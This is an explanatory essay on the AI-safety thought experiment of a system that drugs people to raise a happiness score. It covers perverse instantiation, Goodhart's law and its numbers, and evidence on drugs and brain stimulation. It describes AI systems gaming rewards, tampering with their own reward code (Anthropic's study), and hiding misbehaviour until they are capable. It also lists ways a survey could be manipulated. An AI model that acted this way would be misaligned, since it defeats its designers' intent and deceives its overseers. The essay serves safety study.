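# Drugging people to raise a happiness score: absurd routes to a high reward, and the proposed remedies

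## What is the drugging example, and what is it meant to show?

The drugging example is a thought experiment in AI safety, the field that studies how artificial intelligence could do harm and how to prevent it. Designers give a powerful AI system the single task of making people as happy as possible. The system cannot observe happiness directly, so they have it ask people how happy they are and use the answers as its score. A euphoric drug would raise that score faster and further than better schools or shorter working hours. The system therefore drugs the population and earns an excellent score, though nobody who commissioned it wanted this.

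Other versions replace the drug with electrodes or paralysed faces. In all of them the machine does what its designers built it to do, without malice or malfunction. The example is meant to show that a harmless-sounding goal and a competent search for ways to achieve it can be enough to produce an outcome that everyone involved would have rejected. The claim is conditional and does not depend on anyone expecting a machine to use this particular drug.

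### The argument in premises

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes this as developers defining a "reward" and leaving the software to work out how to maximise it. The *reward*, or score, is a number that the system's training or design pushes it to make as large as possible. Here it is the average of people's answers about how happy they are, their *reported happiness*. The *intended objective* is what the designers wanted that number to stand for, presumably that people's lives go well. Nobody can measure that directly, so the answers serve as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the intended objective. A *policy* is a rule for what the system does in each situation, for instance "wherever the average falls below eight, add a sedative to the water".

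With those terms the story becomes an argument:

1. The reward is a proxy. In ordinary conditions it rises and falls with the intended objective, but the two are different things.
2. The system searches widely, including among policies that its designers never had in mind.
3. Some available policy raises the proxy and defeats its purpose, and it raises the proxy further than any policy the designers would accept.
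4. Nothing in the reward counts against that policy, or nothing heavy enough to change the ranking.

It follows that the system will select a policy its designers would reject. A policy that scores highly by defeating the purpose of the score is called a *degenerate strategy*.

Suppose, for illustration, that people rate their happiness from 0 to 10 and the average is 6.8. The best programme of public services would raise it to 7.4, and the drug would raise it to 9.5. A system that compares only these averages picks the drug, by a margin of 2.1 points. If the designers subtract a penalty of one point for medicating people without consent, the system still picks the drug. The penalty has to exceed 2.1 points before it picks the public services instead, and the designers can set such a penalty only if they have already thought of the drug.

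Let R(π) be the reward the system expects from a policy π after all penalties, and let G be the set of policies the designers would accept. If the system can find a policy d outside G with R(d) > R(g) for every g in G, then the policy with the highest reward lies outside G. That policy may be d or another that scores even higher. The proof is one line long, so the interesting disagreements are about whether the premises are true of any real system.

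Premise 2 depends partly on what the planner is able to do. A planner that can only choose between parks, clinics and wage subsidies will never use the drug, however badly its designers chose the reward. Premise 3 contains a value judgement as well as a fact about drugs, since someone who thinks that only pleasure matters might deny that the drug defeats the purpose. Designers could address premise 4 by writing in a prohibition, but people leave things out of their instructions because the things do not occur to them. A commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) attributes this to human "biases and filters": a programmer who writes "make people smile" pictures a machine telling jokes and does not consider the other ways of producing a smile.

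### From smiling faces to pleasure centres

*Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes from an online reading group, traces the general motif to genies and King Midas, and cites the 1947 story *With Folded Hands* as an early application to intelligent machines. One participant in the discussion pointed out that a genie in a folk tale looks for a way to trick the person making the wish, whereas the machine in these arguments pursues the wish as stated, at the expense of whatever the wish left out.

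The modern examples go back to a proposal for making AI safe. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, rejected the idea of governing machines by fixed laws, because laws are ambiguous and he worried that a super-intelligent machine would look for loopholes in them, as a lawyer might. He wanted machines whose basic emotion was love for all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were not.

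Hibbard himself saw some of the danger. If a machine had to maximise a single number, such as average human happiness, its behaviour might be reinforced when unhappy people died, since their deaths would raise the average. He preferred the model of a mother who values each of her children and gives her attention to those who need it most.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed the proposal in a book chapter he circulated in draft in 2006. He asked whether a neural network that learned to recognise smiling human faces would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley-face, and whether a superintelligence rewarded by that network would then cover the galaxy in molecular smiley-faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that even existing networks could learn to tell human faces from smiley-faces, and that the scenario required a machine intelligent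 enough to control a galaxy but not intelligent enough to recognise a face. Whether such a machine is a coherent idea has been in dispute ever since.

Yudkowsky's longer answer has two parts, which locate the fault in different places. The first is about learning from examples. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, and 2 raised to *that* number of ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. Any realistic set of labelled photographs rules out only some of these sortings. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky imagines a training set with smiles on one side and frowns, cats, a boat and a car on the other. One rule that fits this set perfectly would later classify molecular smiley-faces as non-smiles, and another would classify them as smiles. Since the examples fit both rules, which one the network learns depends on its inductive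 bias, meaning its built-in tendency to generalise in one way over another.

In the second part he supposes, for the sake of argument, that the machine learns exactly Hibbard's concept of a smile, which excludes drawings and sculptures. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into a permanent smile and then manufacture more smiling faces.

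The recogniser makes a mistake with the molecular smiley-faces, because it counts something that is not a smile. It identifies the wired faces' smiles correctly, but those smiles no longer show that people are happy. The drugging example has the same form as the wired faces, because people really do give high answers and the system counts them correctly. I think most readers would agree that this makes it a stronger case than the molecular smiley-faces, since better recognition would not prevent it.

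Hibbard later came to share that view of his own proposal. By 2008 he wanted the machine to recognise and promote "long-term life satisfaction" instead of facial expressions. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), he still rejected the smiley-face story but acknowledged what he called the true error, which was that the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014), he proposed a repair in which people at one point in time judge outcomes at another.

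In a 2012 *New Yorker* article, "Moral Machines", Gary Marcus wrote that an all-powerful computer with the goal of maximising human pleasure "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip". The phrase caught on partly because Loosemore (2014) quoted it in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, which attacks the whole family of such scenarios. The same paper reproduces a version by Luke Muehlhauser, from a 2013 list of questions and answers, in which a superintelligence rewires human brains so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Muehlhauser's reasoning is that the jars might be easier to provide than a utopia that caters to the complicated wishes people have now.

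The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the pattern its best-known name, *perverse instantiation*, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us* paraphrases the term as an AI discovering a way to satisfy its final goal that violates the intentions of the programmers who set that goal. Bostrom develops the idea through a series of attempted corrections, which the IEET commentary follows. The programmers begin with "make us smile", and the machine paralyses people's facial muscles into a smile. They add that it must not interfere directly with the muscles, so it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they give up on smiles and ask it to "make us happy", it implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Bates (2016), in a reader's review of the book, mentions another variant in which the machine uploads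 people's minds to computers and gives them the digital equivalent of a drug.

The first two goals name only smiling, an outward sign of happiness, so a reader could object that the programmers should have asked for what they wanted. The third goal, happiness, matters more because it is closer to what they wanted, and the machine still finds a shortcut.

Bostrom also describes how such a failure could stay hidden during development. In the book passage published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being pleasant company and making money. It gets better at all of these as it grows more capable, until it works out that electrodes would make the sponsor happy more reliably. In terms of the argument above, the reward was a poor proxy from the start, and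 premise 2 became true later. Early good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about the reward, because a less capable system may behave the same way whether its reward is good or bad.

### Two harmless cases

Nobody has built a machine that drugs a population, but smaller systems have found degenerate strategies. In the clearest case, from 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing video game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. They wanted it to race, but it scored more by circling through the same few targets indefinitely, and it never finished. All four premises hold in this case: points were a proxy for racing well, the agent tried behaviour that a human player would have thought pointless, circling earned more than finishing, and the score did not sufficiently penalise failing to finish.

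The other, older case is EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries in many fields by inventing and revising its own rules of thumb. It rated each rule by how often the rule had contributed to a good result. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy describes a rule that emerged in the program and did nothing but find highly rated rules and add itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. Its rating soared because it appeared to have contributed to everything good that happened in the system, although it had contributed nothing.

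Both cases support the logic of the argument and show that a system can arrive at a degenerate strategy without being very intelligent. They are much weaker evidence for the drugging scenario itself, where the machine would need to understand people well enough to manipulate them and have the power to do it.

### Reward hacking and wireheading

*Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, means getting a high reward without achieving the intended objective. The boat is a pure example because it did not tamper with the scoring system. The game awarded every point according to its rules, but those rules rewarded the wrong thing.

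*Wireheading* means producing the reward signal directly, without doing what normally earns it. The word comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to send current into their own brains, and writers apply it to both people and machines. Yampolskiy counts drug use as a classic human form of it, including caffeine, alcohol, heroin, LSD and mushrooms. A machine would wirehead by altering its own reward signal, for example by setting the stored value to its maximum. *Reward tampering*, a closely related term, means interfering with the process that computes or supplies the reward. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) treats tampering as a more troubling special form of specification gaming and compares it to an employee hacking the payroll system to add a zero to a salary.

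EURISKO is hard to class with either the boat or the payroll hacker. The self-crediting rule left the formula for ratings alone but falsified the record that the formula used. On other nights the program went further and changed its own standards of judgement, so that making no errors counted for as much as making discoveries. It then met the new standard by doing nothing until morning, and Lenat would come in to find it "dead".

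The same Anthropic study tested whether the milder fault can lead to the more serious one. The researchers trained a language model in a series of settings that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, beginning with flattery of the user's political views, and then gave it access to a copy of the code for its own reward. The model tampered with the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, although nobody had trained it to do so. A model without the training in cheating never tampered in 100,000 trials. The effect was rare, and the researchers had deliberately created the conditions for it, including a private scratchpad where the model could plan.

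On these definitions, the machine in the drugging example is reward hacking, and the people are being wireheaded. The machine doesn't tamper with its own reward signal. It earns its score from people's real answers, which it changes by drugging them. Yampolskiy also describes a machine that wireheads humanity into contentment with the world as it is and collects the reward for making everyone happy. The boundary between reward hacking and wireheading is not entirely firm, though. If the reward consists of people's answers, then the people are part of the system that supplies it, and drugging them is also a way of tampering with a sensor.

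Lenat dealt with EURISKO's cheating by moving the code that computed its rewards to a place where the program could not modify it. The same precaution would stop a happiness-maximising system from writing a ten into its own memory, but it would not stop the system from drugging people, because the drug changes what they answer before the answers reach the code.

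## How can reported happiness rise without people being better off?

The drugging argument holds only if some policy could raise the happiness score while defeating its purpose. Whether one exists depends on how the score is produced. A person's circumstances affect how they feel, and their feelings and expectations shape how they judge their life as a whole. When an interviewer asks, they give that judgement as a number. A survey office records the numbers from a sample of the population, and a program averages them to produce the reward. Each step depends on the one before it, but also on other things that a planner could change directly.

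| Link | One way to raise the number there | What need not improve |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | Improve health, housing or work | – |
| Feeling | Drug people | Circumstances |
| Judgement | Lower people's expectations | Circumstances and feelings |
| Spoken report | Press people to answer well | Circumstances, feelings and judgements |
| Recorded data | Leave unhappy people out of the sample | Anything in anyone's life |
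| Reward | Edit the records | Anything in anyone's life |

Of the methods in the table, only improving people's circumstances does what the designers wanted, and it is usually the slowest and most expensive. If the unhappiest fifth of the population in the earlier illustration average 3.5, leaving them out of the sample immediately raises the score from 6.8 to 7.6, which is higher than the 7.4 that the best public services would achieve. Hibbard worried that a machine might gain from the deaths of unhappy people, which would raise the average in the same way. Editing the records can raise the score even further, to a perfect 10.

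### What the answers depend on

Many surveys use a scale from 0 to 10. Britain's Office for National Statistics asks people how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays, where 0 is "not at all" and 10 is "completely". In the Gallup World Poll, people imagine a ladder whose top rung, number 10, is the best possible life for them. The American General Social Survey offers only three choices: very happy, pretty happy and not too happy.

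Reports of happiness are informative. *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (Frey and Stutzer, 2008) cites evidence that people who report being happy smile more in company, sleep better and are less likely to kill themselves, and that their friends and spouses also rate them as happy. A designer might therefore reasonably choose reported happiness as a proxy. *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* (Frey and Gallus, 2013) adds that random influences, such as the weather on the day of the interview, cancel out when a survey averages many answers.

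The order of survey questions can push everyone's answers in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel out in the average. In American polling data, the economist Angus Deaton found that people rated their lives lower when interviewers asked about politics first, and the drop was larger than the one during the worst of the 2008 financial crisis. A planner using that questionnaire could raise reported happiness by moving the political questions to the end, without making anyone better off. Frey and Stutzer also list the wording of the question, the choice of scale and the respondent's mood as sources of bias.

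People can also change how they use the scale. Someone who called her life a 7 before a serious illness may call much the same life an 8 afterwards, because the illness has changed her idea of what a 3 is like. A researcher who sees only her answers can't tell whether her life improved or her use of the scale changed. This ambiguity affects one of the best-known findings about happiness, that people adapt. Frey and Stutzer describe a study that followed people over time and found that life satisfaction fell after a moderate disability but had almost recovered two years later. After a severe disability, the recovery was incomplete. People with a moderate disability may really have come to feel nearly as well as before, or some of them may have stopped comparing themselves with their former selves.

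Expectations also affect reported happiness. According to the research that Frey and Stutzer review, two-thirds or more of the benefit of a pay rise wears off within about a year, as people come to want more. A planner could do the reverse and persuade people to expect little. For example, state media might raise average reported happiness by dwelling on how badly people live in other countries, without any change in wages. This is harder to condemn outright than editing the records, because learning to want less is also old advice for living well, and people who follow it may feel happier as well as report higher scores.

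Some researchers try to measure feelings more directly than by asking a single question about life as a whole. In the Day Reconstruction Method, people divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt in each. The U-index, which builds on this method, is the share of the day a person spends in episodes whose strongest feeling is negative. With such measures, a planner could not raise the score just by lowering people's expectations, but could still raise it by drugging them. A drug that dulled every unpleasant feeling would bring the U-index to a perfect zero, even if it added no pleasure. Brain scans would not provide an independent standard either, because, as Frey and Stutzer point out, a physiological measure is only as good as the self-reports used to calibrate it.

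### A government with a happiness target

Economists have described a version of this problem in politics. Bhutan announced in the 1970s that it wanted to maximise Gross National Happiness, and by 2008 Britain and Australia had committed to national measures of well-being. Frey and Stutzer supported measuring happiness but opposed making its total the goal of policy. They wrote that once the figure mattered politically, governments, officials and interest groups would have an incentive to manipulate it, and citizens to misstate how happy they were. They cited Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical relationship tends to collapse once people use it for control.

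They start from a government's objective, which they write as G(H, P, I). H is what the government's members believe makes people happy, P is their private benefit from holding power, and I is their ideological aims. The government pursues this mixture while it expects to be re-elected. When re-election is in doubt, it pursues votes instead, and the policies that win votes may not make people happy. So the government has its own reasons to want a high index, whether or not people are happier.

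Frey and Gallus list ways a government could raise reported happiness without making people better off. It could use the media to lift the public mood before a survey, or arrange the questions to encourage happier answers. It could exclude prisoners and include tourists. It could follow up with non-respondents who seem likely to be happy, but not with those in areas of high unemployment. Afterwards, it could discard unwelcome responses as insincere, or simply change them. An auditor would struggle to detect changed answers, because there is no observable fact to check a person's reported satisfaction against. If all else failed, the government could make a more flattering indicator the official one.

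Citizens could distort the index too. In one of Frey and Gallus's examples, a left-wing voter under a right-wing government understates her happiness to punish it, while a right-wing voter overstates his to show support. They say nobody can tell in advance which group would prevail, so on their account this misreporting would make the index less accurate but would not necessarily raise it.

Frey and Gallus take their evidence from other statistics. Governments have removed the long-term unemployed from the unemployment count, and several European countries, notably Greece and Italy, used accounting tricks to meet the debt and deficit limits for joining the euro. These cases make it plausible that governments would manipulate a happiness index too. They do not show that the manipulation would be worse, as Frey and Gallus claim on the ground that subjective answers are easier to manipulate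 than most components of national income. *Happiness and Public Policies* (2022) repeats that comparison and concludes that constitutional safeguards could reduce the distortions but never eliminate them. Frey and Gallus recommend publishing many indicators at once, since a politician finds it harder to falsify twenty numbers consistently than one. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, still rejects the maximising approach for much the same reasons.

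A machine that maximised the index would have no party and no private interests, so P and I drop out of the formula, but that does not make it safer. The machine in the drugging example has no purpose except raising the index, while politicians who manipulate an index usually have some other purpose and also face voters, journalists and their own consciences.

### Would a hallucinogen raise the score?

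The drug's average of 9.5 in the earlier illustration was invented for the arithmetic. Trials with healthy volunteers give some idea of what real drugs do. Most recent research on psychedelics concerns psilocybin, the active compound in hallucinogenic mushrooms, and LSD, a synthetic drug with similar effects.

Many volunteers who take psychedelics in studies say afterwards that the experience did them good. In *The phenomenology of psilocybin’s experience mediates subsequent persistent psychological effects*, 24 of 39 participants said psilocybin had increased their well-being or life satisfaction moderately or very much, and 13 called the session one of the five most meaningful experiences of their lives. In *Acute and post-acute neurobehavioral responses to lysergic acid diethylamide in healthy subjects*, a randomised trial, most of the 43 people included in the analysis said LSD had improved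 their well-being. All of them also recognised when they had taken the full dose, so their expectations could have influenced their answers.

These people were judging what the drug had done for them. In a happiness survey, people rate how satisfied they are, with no mention of a drug. The results can differ, as they did in an influential psilocybin trial by Roland Griffiths and colleagues. Participants credited the drug with improving their well-being, and people who knew them noticed better behaviour and attitudes two months later. Yet their scores on a standard questionnaire about positive and negative moods showed no significant change. The drug may have done little for their moods, or an overwhelming experience may have changed how they used the scale. The participants were also unusual. *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects* points out that all of them took part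 in religious or spiritual activities, and that the researchers spent eight hours preparing them and conveyed during that time that the session might bring greater awareness and insight.

Studies that ask people the same questions before and after a psychedelic session disagree about how long any benefit lasts. *Improvements in well-being following naturalistic psychedelic use and underlying mechanisms of change* followed older adults who attended psychedelic group sessions. Their scores on a well-being questionnaire that runs from 14 to 70 were about four points higher after two weeks and about three points higher after four weeks. By six months the gain was 1.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance. In *Connectedness as a candidate pathway linking psilocybin retreat experiences to sustained wellbeing*, people who attended a guided psilocybin retreat kept most of their improvement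 for a year. Neither study had a control group, and people who choose to go on a psychedelic retreat presumably expect it to help.

Microdosing (taking roughly a tenth to a fifth of an ordinary dose one to three times a week) has allowed a better test of how much expectation contributes. Szigeti, Kartner and colleagues (2021), in *Self-blinding citizen science to explore psychedelic microdosing*, recruited people who already intended to microdose and taught them how to keep themselves from knowing whether they were taking the drug or a placebo. Participants put their own drugs into opaque capsules, prepared identical empty ones, packed the capsules into weekly envelopes marked with codes, and shuffled the envelopes. Only the researchers could work out from the codes what each person had taken. The random draw gave each participant four weeks with microdoses, four weeks of placebo, or two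 weeks of each. Of the 240 who started, 191 finished.

People in all three groups became more mindful and less paranoid, according to their questionnaires. Well-being and life satisfaction rose significantly only in the group that microdosed for all four weeks. But the study could not establish that this group improved more than the placebo group, which is the comparison needed to show an effect of the drug. On life satisfaction, measured on a scale from 5 to 35, the microdosers gained 0.4 points more than the placebo group, with a margin of error of 1.7 points.

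Participants' beliefs about what they had taken affected their scores more than the actual contents did. The researchers compared people who had swallowed the same kind of capsule but guessed differently about its contents, and in 21 of 22 comparisons those who thought it was a microdose scored better. Among people who made the same guess, the real contents affected only how strongly they felt a drug. One participant experienced what felt like a powerful change of consciousness and was astonished to learn that every capsule had been empty. Participants recorded their guesses after completing the other questions, so a good day may have led some of them to guess that they had taken the drug. They were also mostly enthusiasts, and nobody checked the purity of what they took. Even so, the study suggests that a maximiser would need fewer resources to convince people they had taken something wonderful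 than to drug them.

Larger doses of LSD have stronger effects, and *Acute effects of LSD on amygdala activity during processing of fearful stimuli* notes that they are more likely to cause anxiety, although people still describe the overall experience as positive. *Psychedelic Social Psychology*, a review by Vannoy and Lyubomirsky, names fear and panic as the most common acute psychological effects and reports that outcomes depend on the person's state of mind and surroundings. It also cites an online survey of psilocybin users in which 11 per cent reported mood changes and depressive symptoms two to four weeks later. Most trials exclude volunteers with serious health problems and supervise the rest carefully. A system that put LSD into the water supply would do neither, and people who did not know why they were hallucinating would probably be terrified.

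Tolerance is another obstacle to raising the score with LSD. When Harris Isbell and colleagues gave volunteers the drug every day in the 1950s, most of the effect disappeared within a few days and returned only after a break of similar length. Daily doses would therefore soon stop working. If people took a dose once a week and it lasted 12 hours, the drug would be active for only 7 per cent of the time, so a survey that reached people on random days would mostly miss the effect.

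On this evidence, a hallucinogen would be a poor choice for a maximiser. Its effects are short, unpredictable and obvious to everyone, and the lasting benefits are uncertain even among people who wanted the drug. MDMA, the drug sold as ecstasy, would be a better choice because it reliably increases feelings of happiness, love and trust, but Vannoy and Lyubomirsky report depression and anxiety among its side effects. A planner could still use the later links in the chain, but the evidence counts against the idea that a machine could find an existing drug that produces permanent bliss.

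### What the rats did

Electrodes seem to avoid the problem of tolerance, but the experiments that gave this impression are often misreported. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, noticed that rats with electrodes in the septal area of the brain kept returning to the place where they had received current. Olds and Milner then trained rats to press a lever for short bursts of current, which showed that electrical stimulation of the brain could act as a reward.

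The story that the rats pressed until they starved comes from later experiments in which rats had access to food and stimulation together for only a limited time each day. Some chose the stimulation over food and starved. How long rats kept pressing also depended heavily on where the electrode was. In a 48-hour test, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed until they were exhausted, while those with electrodes in the telencephalon, at the front of the brain, slowed down sharply after four to eight hours.

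A rat that presses a lever thousands of times an hour to stimulate its brain clearly wants to press it. This is weaker evidence that the rat enjoys the stimulation, and animals that work to start it will often work to stop it as well. The few reports about people are mixed. A patient of the psychiatrist Robert Heath described feelings of pleasure and warmth in 1972 and protested when the researchers took the device away. Another patient, whose case appeared in 1986, spent whole days stimulating herself at home, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger that adjusted the current. Asked to rate her life from 0 to 10, she may well not have said 10. A maximiser of reported happiness would need a device that made people satisfied, but the devices in these experiments mostly made animals and people want more stimulation.

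### Feeling happy and living well

Suppose a future device made people feel wonderful for life, without causing tolerance, fear or craving. Their feelings, judgements and answers would then agree, and the survey would be accurate. Whether anything would have gone wrong is a philosophical question.

In *An Outline of a System of Utilitarian Ethics*, J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian who knew of Olds and Milner's work, imagined a future in which people work a few hours a week and spend the rest of their time at a switch, stimulating different regions of their own brains. The prospect repelled him, but his theory gave him no easy way to say why. He suggested, among other things, that "happy" is partly a word of approval. On this view, someone who calls the electrode operator happy is saying that the operator is contented and enjoying himself, and is also content to think of him in that state. So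 someone repelled by the operator's life can deny that he is happy without disputing how he feels. Smart also allowed that a person who had tried the electrodes might lose this distaste.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Inside, they would believe it was real. He thought most people would refuse to plug in, for three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just to experience doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is not brave or kind or witty. And the machine confines them to a reality that other people have made. If he is right, something besides experience matters to people, and even a perfect score for experience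 would not measure it.

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky recounts a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted pills that would simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be far more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky replied that he would make sure never to take them. He holds that a discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone takes joy in it. He also cares whether people reach their state by their own efforts, even if they would never find out that someone had manipulated them. One reader doubted that such a pill was possible, because the mind would search for the accomplishment behind the joy and find nothing.

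Most people's reluctance to plug into Nozick's experience machine may have less to do with valuing contact with reality than he thought. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) asked ordinary respondents about different technologies. More people would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than would plug into the machine, and more still would take a pill that improved how well they functioned. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked people to suppose that they were already in a machine and could leave. In the simplest version of his question, only about half wanted to leave. If people cared most about contact with reality, nearly everyone should have wanted to. Some of the resistance to Nozick's machine therefore seems to come from a dislike of tanks and wires, or of giving up the life one already has.

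Hedonists, who believe that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain, draw on results like these. They argue that our intuitions about the machine are untrustworthy because we cannot help imagining that it will break down or that our families will suffer while we are in it. They can also explain why people value truth and achievement, since pursuing them has usually been the best way to be happy. If a system drugged people into real and lasting happiness, and nobody suffered for it, hedonists would say that the system had succeeded and that the horror others feel is a prejudice.

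The pill studies weaken the claim that almost everyone rejects artificial happiness, but the popularity of the pill for better functioning suggests that people care about what they can do as well as how they feel. The studies also record what people would choose for themselves, whereas the people in the drugging example get no choice. *Happiness*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, presents the main alternative to hedonism. On this view, several things, including knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not they enjoy them. If autonomy is also one of these goods, imposing an experience on someone will rarely make their life better. The textbook also raises a difficulty. If nothing benefits a person unless it respects their autonomy and makes them happy, it is unclear what the other goods add.

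In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) argues that an agent trained by reinforcement learning reasons like a hedonistic act utilitarian, who judges every act by the pleasure it produces, with the reward signal standing in for pleasure. The reasoning has the same form, but a hedonist wants people to feel pleasure, whereas the machine in the example is rewarded when they report high scores. A drug that made everyone say "ten" while they felt nothing would earn the machine the maximum reward, and a hedonist would have as much reason as anyone else to call that a disaster.

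## Why does harder optimisation favour such strategies?

The drugging argument depends on how hard the system searches, as well as on flaws in the score. Like a happiness score, exam results and hospital waiting-time figures can improve in many ways that help nobody, yet people rely on them every day without disaster. A planner that compares ten policies will probably settle on a reasonable one, but a planner that compares a hundred thousand may not, even if both use the same score and choose from the same kinds of policy.

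### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's original remark was about monetary policy. The sentence now quoted as his law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit the rewording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

The law covers several different mechanisms. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four in 2018, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, later used their list to interpret experiments on language models. All four could affect a happiness survey:

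- *Regressional*: the score contains some luck. The town with the highest average partly owes its place to a lucky sample, and will probably do worse next year.
- *Extremal*: a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions breaks down at the extremes. A person who answers 9 is usually living well, but a national average of 9.5 might mean that someone had drugged the country.
- *Causal*: the score and the goal go together without the score producing the goal. Happy people smile more, but forcing people to smile does not make them happy.
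- *Adversarial*: someone manipulates the measure, like the officials who discard unwelcome answers.

### A search with numbers

Suppose that a policy's score is its true benefit plus an error, and that the two are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The benefit and the error vary equally, so on average half of any high score is benefit. In general, as Gao and colleagues show, the benefit's average share of the score is its variance divided by the sum of the two variances.

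The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The scores here have a standard deviation of √2, so the top-scoring policy of 100 scores about 3.55. Its expected benefit is half that, about 1.8. The top-scoring policy of 10,000 scores about 5.45 and has an expected benefit of about 2.7. Both scores overstate the benefit, but the larger search still found a better policy.

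Now suppose one policy in 10,000 is to drug the population, which has a score of 8 and a benefit of −10. The planner draws policies at random and adopts the one with the highest score. A search of N policies includes drugging with probability 1 − 0.9999^N. When it does, the planner nearly always adopts drugging, because only about one ordinary policy in 130 million scores above 8.

| Policies searched | Chance of finding the drug | Score of the best ordinary policy | Benefit of the best ordinary policy | Average benefit of the policy adopted |
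|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 5.4 | 2.7 | −5.3 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 6.2 | 3.1 | −10.0 |

The average benefit is highest when the search covers roughly 200 policies, and it collapses in larger searches. Testing the score on ordinary cases would give the designers little warning, because the correlation between score and benefit across all policies is 0.71 without the drug and 0.70 with it.

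The result depends on the drug's high score as well as its harm. If the drug scored 5 instead of 8, a search of 100,000 policies would also find about 20 ordinary policies that beat it, and the planner would almost never choose it. A harder search would then be safer than a moderate one. The danger arises when a harmful policy scores higher than any acceptable policy can, which is the third premise of the original argument.

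### Heavy-tailed errors

Even without a drug, searching harder can stop helping. Under a normal distribution, an error above 10 would turn up only about once in 10²³ draws. A *heavy-tailed* distribution makes such large errors much more common. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², for any x of at least 1, so that one policy in 100 has an error above 10. The winner among 10,000 policies then typically scores about 120, and nearly all of that is error. Its expected benefit is about 0.03, compared with about 0.3 for the winner among 100. As the search grows, the expected benefit falls towards zero, which is what the planner would get by picking a policy at random.

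El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a *weak* form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a *strong* form, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form applies. The heavy-tailed example is a case of the weak form. Explaining the drugging case requires the strong form, which depends partly on whether the error is connected to the benefit.

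Majka and El-Mhamdi allow the benefit and the error to be related. If the two are jointly normal and the benefit varies more than the error, the expected benefit keeps rising with the score, however they are correlated. They also construct a case in which a heavy-tailed error tends to be largest where the benefit is smallest, so that the expected benefit falls to its minimum as the score rises. Drugging people resembles this second case because it both inflates their answers and damages their lives. But Majka and El-Mhamdi chose that dependence to make a mathematical point, so it isn't evidence of how often real measures behave this way.

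There is a little evidence about how heavy the tails of the error are in practice. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined several reward models, networks trained to predict which answers people will prefer, and found their scores consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward may differ, since heavy tails are common in real-world applications.

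### What the score leaves out

So far the error has been a random number, but it can also arise because the score omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, and a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. A robot keeps raising a score that depends on only some of the attributes.

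They prove that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could raise the score by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources on one that counts, so the state would not be final.

Suppose that the value of a situation to people is the sum of reported happiness, lucidity, health and liberty, and that the squares of these four can add up to at most 100. Only reported happiness counts towards the robot's score, and the robot raises it by reducing the other three equally. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same arithmetic for a website that recommends content.

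| Reported happiness | Lucidity, health and liberty (each) | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 19.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.0 |

The robot's first changes are improvements, because reported happiness starts low and can be raised with little harm. Once it passes 5, each further point does more harm than good, but the score keeps rising.

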